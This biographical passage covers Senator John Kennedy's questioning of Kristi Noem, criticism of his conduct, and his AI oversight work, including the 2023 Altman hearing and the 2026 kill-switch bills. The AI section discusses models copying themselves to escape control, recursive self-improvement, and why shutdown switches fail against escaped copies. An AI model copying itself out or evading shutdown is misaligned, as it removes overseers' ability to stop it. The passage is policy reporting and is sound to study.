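Kennedy began by congratulating Noem on securing the border, according to the transcript in Rev's *DHS Oversight Hearings Day One*, and had her agree that vetting people there was prudent and not racist. He then brought up her policy of reviewing contracts herself, which she said had saved taxpayers more than $13.2 billion. He asked how she reconciled that concern for waste with spending $220 million on ads that featured her.

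Noem said that Trump had asked her to get the message out, and that career officials had chosen the firms through competitive bidding. Kennedy replied that his research showed no bidding. One of the firms, Safe America Media, had existed for 11 days when the department picked it. Most of the money had gone to the Strategy Group, whose head was married to Noem's former spokesperson. Noem said she had played no part in choosing the contractors. Kennedy asked several times whether Trump had approved the spending in advance. "Did the president know you were going to do this?" he asked, and she said yes.

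He used the rest of his ten minutes on Minneapolis, where federal agents had killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Noem had said that the incidents appeared to be domestic terrorism. Kennedy asked whether it was fair to blame those words on Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff. She denied blaming Miller and said the claim came from anonymous sources. Kennedy replied that the article quoted her on the record.

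Kennedy was right about the bidding. At the same hearing, Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, cited a government website that described a $143 million contract for the campaign as no-bid, according to his office's *Welch Grills Secretary Noem on DHS Abuses and Mismanagement* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *'As Dead as Fried Chicken'* (2026) reported that Noem conceded the point to a House committee the next day. The department's inspector general later opened an investigation into the campaign, according to The Daily Beast.

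Trump fired Noem on March 5, two days after Kennedy questioned her, and chose Senator Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma to replace her (Price, 2026, *Trump fires Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem*). Noem received a new post as a special envoy.

Evidence beyond the timing supports crediting Kennedy with a role in Noem's departure. Williams, Alvarez and colleagues reported in *How Kristi Noem finally lost Trump* that he had warned the White House on the Sunday before the hearing that he would not go easy on her. Trump called him on Tuesday evening, angry, and mentioned Mullin as a possible successor. A White House official told them that after the hearing it became clear "it was time" for her to go. Kennedy said in Mediaite's *GOP Senator Knew Kristi Noem ‘Was Dead as Fried Chicken’* that Trump was "mad as a mama wasp" and denied having anything to do with the ads.

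But Noem was in trouble well before Kennedy spoke. In the Washington Examiner's *'When, not if'*, a longtime Trump adviser said the president had considered replacing her in late January. Officials also blamed her for the Minneapolis shootings, delays in disaster aid and feuds with the heads of other agencies. Axios' *How the ice finally broke under Kristi Noem* (2026) also reported a plan to spend more than $270 million on three planes, including a Boeing 737 with a bedroom and bar. Trump denied that the ads were the last straw.

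Noem would probably have left anyway, but Kennedy's questions probably determined when. They led her to say under oath that Trump had approved a campaign he did not want to be associated with. The Inter-Mountain (2026) reports that Trump told NBC News he had not known about the campaign and had "spent less money than that to become president".

Kennedy caught Noem in a false statement about the bidding, but the answer that angered Trump may well have been accurate. Two senior White House officials had told Axios the year before that Trump knew about the ads, and another said Trump had watched versions of them and criticized one. In early 2025, Noem had told a conservative conference that Trump asked her to thank him in the first ad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump confirms frustration over Noem’s $220 million ad campaign*.

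### Criticism of his manner

Kennedy defended his treatment of Noem by saying, "I did my job as a senator." He said he would call out wasteful spending no matter who was responsible. He also said it was not personal, though his critics think other exchanges were very personal.

The harshest criticism followed a hearing on hate crimes on September 17, 2024. Maya Berry, executive director of the Arab American Institute, testified about threats to Arab Americans and others. Kennedy asked her whether she supported Hamas, then Hezbollah, then Iran. Berry said it was disappointing to hear this as an Arab American witness, and added, "I do not support Hamas." Kennedy complained that she couldn't bring herself to say no, though she had just done so about Hamas. He finished by telling her, "You should hide your head in a bag." Dick Durbin, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, was among those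 who criticized him.

Kennedy's exchange with Berry is much harder to defend than the quizzes. Petersen and Bjelkengren were seeking lifetime appointments, and Noem ran a department. Berry was a witness on a different subject, and the questions didn't test anything in her testimony.

He had faced similar complaints in other committees. In 2021 he told Saule Omarova, a Soviet-born law professor whom Biden had nominated as a bank regulator, that he didn't know whether to call her "professor or comrade". Senator Sherrod Brown accused him of character assassination. In 2023 he said that without the American people, Mexicans would, figuratively speaking, be living in a tent and eating cat food. The remark started a diplomatic row.

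Other critics say Kennedy, an Oxford-educated lawyer and former Democrat, is playing a folksy country character for television. He may be performing, but he talked this way long before he had a national audience. As treasurer in 2015 he was already joking about geese and weed killer, and in 2008 John Breaux was warning voters that he would be a "bombastic" senator. The style has been popular. Morning Consult polling in April 2024 put him among the ten most popular senators in their home states, and his 2025 book, *How to Test Negative for Stupid*, sold nearly half a million copies in about three months.

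### Other Senate work and current standing

Kennedy's most important law is probably the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Trump signed in December 2020. American regulators inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, but China had long refused to allow inspections there. The Act bars trading in a company's shares if regulators cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. China gave the inspectors access in 2022. Kennedy's office says no Louisiana senator has passed more bills in a first term. He has sometimes voted with Democrats on business regulation. In May 2018 he was one of three Republicans who voted to restore net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block or slow particular websites. He said the main question was whether people trusted their cable company. The Senate passed the measure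 52–47, but the House never voted on it.

He won a second term in 2022 with 62% of the vote, beating 12 opponents in the open primary without a runoff. He carried every parish except Orleans. His term runs until January 2029, and in November 2026 he said he was focused on re-election but did not rule out running for president. Louisiana has since replaced the open primary for Senate races with party primaries, so next time he would first have to win over Republican voters.

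Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which will put Kennedy back in the minority. A Democratic chair will then set the Judiciary Committee's agenda, and Republicans will no longer be able to approve Trump's nominees in committee without Democratic votes. Kennedy will still have time to ask questions at hearings, and he will still vote. He will also become Louisiana's senior senator when Bill Cassidy leaves office that month, and as long as the committee keeps the blue slip, he will have a say over who becomes a district judge in the state.

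## His part in AI oversight: hearings and bills since 2023

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first in a planned series of hearings on how to regulate AI. Kennedy, a Republican member of the subcommittee, attended. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice. Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing the AI methods of the day.

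Before Kennedy's turn, Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, asked the witnesses whether a new federal agency should license AI systems. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary, though she said some tools might need a license.

### Kennedy's question round

Kennedy began by asking the witnesses to accept three "hypotheses", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The first was that many members of Congress do not understand AI. The second was that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating AI in a way that hurt it. The third was that the AI community probably had a "berserk wing" that could kill everyone with AI, on purpose or by accident.

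He then asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". The question was sensible because the second hypothesis is a reason for Congress to hold back and the third is a reason to act. A useful answer therefore had to be a short list of rules that legislators could get right without understanding the technology.

Montgomery went first and asked for transparency. When Kennedy asked what she meant, she said companies should disclose the data they use to train a model and how the model performs, with continuous governance afterward. "Governance by whom?" he asked, and then "Which rules?" and "Such as?" She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would ban some uses of AI as too dangerous. Kennedy restated this as a law that lets people use AI for some purposes and not others. Montgomery replied that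 Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses, and she also called for impact assessments and protection for training data.

Kennedy told Marcus that he wanted specifics and not concepts. Marcus gave him three:

- a safety review before a company releases a product to something like 100 million people, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs
- a "nimble" agency that keeps watching products after release and can recall them
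- public money for research on making AI safe and trustworthy

Kennedy called the first proposal "a good one" but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it, and Marcus replied that Kennedy hadn't asked for three he would agree with.

Altman also made three proposals. He would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license. He would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". He would also have independent experts check whether models meet the standards, rather than relying only on the company or the agency.

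Marcus and Altman both wanted someone outside the company to examine a powerful model before its release, and an agency with the power to act later. But Marcus's review depended on the number of users, while Altman's license depended on what the model could do. Altman's version would cover a dangerous model that few people used, which is closer to Kennedy's third hypothesis. Montgomery's approach depended on the intended purpose. Mazie Hirono, the Hawaii Democrat who questioned the witnesses next, raised the difficulty that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

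Kennedy used his last minute to ask about who would run such a regulator. He asked Altman to send him the details of the tests, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to recommend other people. Kennedy asked if he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him, "You need a lawyer."

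The exchange got a laugh, but staffing an AI regulator is a real problem because many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that build them. Here, the head of one such company was offering to suggest who might oversee it. Kennedy did not pursue the issue beyond the joke, but Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said later in the hearing that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate.

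Kennedy also left out liability, although he had helped write Louisiana's product liability statute. Graham compared AI to a ladder, whose maker can be sued by an injured user. Hawley proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, and Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more. After the hearing, Kennedy sent written questions to Altman and Marcus, and both replied.

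### Later hearings and narrower bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee does not list Kennedy among the senators present at the same subcommittee's hearing on July 25, 2023. At that hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recommended that AI systems have a kill switch that must be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Three years later, Kennedy brought his own kill-switch bill to the Senate floor.

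Before then he worked on narrower bills. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had proposed one of them before the public excitement about ChatGPT. It would have given news organizations an exemption to negotiate as a group with companies such as Google and Facebook over payment for their work. Klobuchar brought it up at the May hearing and told Altman that AI could make the losses of local news "exponentially worse". Altman replied that GPT-4's training had ended in 2021, which made it a poor way to find recent news. Marcus was more worried, because bots were already writing entire news websites that would compete with local papers. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

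In 2023 Kennedy also joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, on the AI Labeling Act. It would have required developers to put a clear notice on images, video and audio made with AI, and to make chatbots identify themselves as AI. Altman had told Hirono in May that labeling generated images would be "a great policy", so the idea had some support in the industry. A label does little against someone who removes it to deceive people, but it would help people recognize ordinary AI content. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

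Two more recent bills concern children. In October 2025, Kennedy backed the ENFORCE Act, which would bring the punishment for making child sexual abuse material with AI closer to that for making it with real children. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the same month, would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. Its sponsors acted after hearing from parents, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt joins Senate colleagues on bill to protect minors* (2025). The Judiciary Committee passed the bill in April 2026.

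All of these bills deal with particular harms from AI that people use deliberately. None of them touches the danger in Kennedy's third hypothesis.

### Two kill-switch bills

Congress turned to that danger in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

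The House bill would require the largest developers to build and maintain a working way to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models, and to report incidents to the government. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use that shutoff mechanism when a model it has released causes catastrophic harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the duty applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with large amounts of computing power. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, which at the maximum rate would reach $500 million in 25 days.

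Supporters presented the bill as good for business. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the switch to brakes, which he called "the reason cars go fast". He argued that customers would trust developers who could stop their own systems.

Kennedy said on the Senate floor that his AI Emergency Button Act has a single requirement, that anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States must give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government could not order its use.

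Kennedy seems to have chosen this version mainly because he thought it could pass. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that his idea looked like the only doable one in the near term. He said a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably also in the lame-duck session after them. Leaving the switch with companies also fits his second hypothesis from 2023, since a Congress that doesn't understand AI does the least damage if it leaves the technical decisions to others.

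There are good arguments for a company-run switch. The developer knows its system best, can act within minutes, and does not have to persuade an official who may be badly informed or politically motivated. But the developer also loses the most money by shutting down, so it might wait for more evidence while the harm spread, and under Kennedy's bill nobody could overrule it. The House bill addresses that case, but it would also give a cabinet department power over some of the country's most valuable products.

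Neither bill would do much about a model that had already copied itself to someone else's computers, because a company can switch off only the computers it controls. Altman had told Kennedy in 2023 that regulators should test for this ability to self-copy. The bills would also do little about models that companies publish for anyone to download, since those copies run on other people's computers too.

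Kennedy's wording covers models that companies sell, so it might also miss systems that developers keep for internal research. On the floor he warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then builds a better one, until people can no longer control the result. That would probably start inside a company's own laboratory. The House bill's shutdown power is likewise limited to models in use outside testing.

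### September 16, 2026

By September the pressure on Congress had grown. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described lawmakers "jolted awake" by a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Hawley had a safety bill. But senators expected neither these proposals nor Kennedy's to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

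Kennedy tried to get around the problem by asking for unanimous consent. The Senate normally needs days to pass a disputed bill, because the majority leader has to give it time on the floor and 60 senators usually have to vote to end debate. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the Senate to pass the bill at once, and it passes without debate or a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The Senate passes many minor bills this way, usually after both parties have checked with their members. The request rarely succeeds for a disputed bill, but it forces an opponent to object in public.

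Kennedy told Everett and Gold beforehand that he was not sure whether anyone would object to the AI "kill switch" bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

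Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned it down because he thought another congressional study would only cause more delay. He said he wanted a balance between innovation and public safety.

The next day, Paul told reporters that regulating something so widespread would require hearing from the people involved and debating the rules. He called it "crazy" to do that for a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that Paul had been right to object.

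Paul's objection about doctors is the easier of his two to answer. Most people wouldn't call a prescription checker an advanced AI model, and a bill can define the term to exclude it. The House version does this with thresholds for revenue and computing power, which exclude nearly every hospital and software firm. Kennedy could have offered to add similar limits.

Paul's complaint about procedure was stronger. Unanimous consent gives senators no chance to amend a bill, and a word like "advanced" is the kind of detail a committee is supposed to settle. The GUARD Act had at least gone through committee. Paul's position was also close to Kennedy's in 2023, when Kennedy warned the witnesses that Congress might regulate AI enthusiastically without understanding it.

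Still, a study committee was a weak substitute. Congress had been studying AI for more than three years. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, met with technology executives and other lawmakers to plan an approach. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) points out that Congress has passed no safeguards on AI development since. Kennedy had good reason to think that a new committee would produce another report, but by refusing it he left the floor with nothing and had no alternative ready.

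Kennedy's larger problem was his own party. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he told Fox News. If Paul hadn't objected, another Republican might well have. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the episode the latest case of Congress trying and failing to advance AI legislation.

Kennedy was probably also wrong about which bill had the best chance. A week earlier, Gold's sources had said it was a safety bill that Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were still drafting. They had good reason to think so, because Thune decides which bills get time on the floor.

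Paul's objection blocked the request, but the bill is still pending, and Kennedy can ask again or seek passage by a regular vote. He has little time, because the bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. He would then have to reintroduce it, and Paul, whose term runs until January 2029, could object again.
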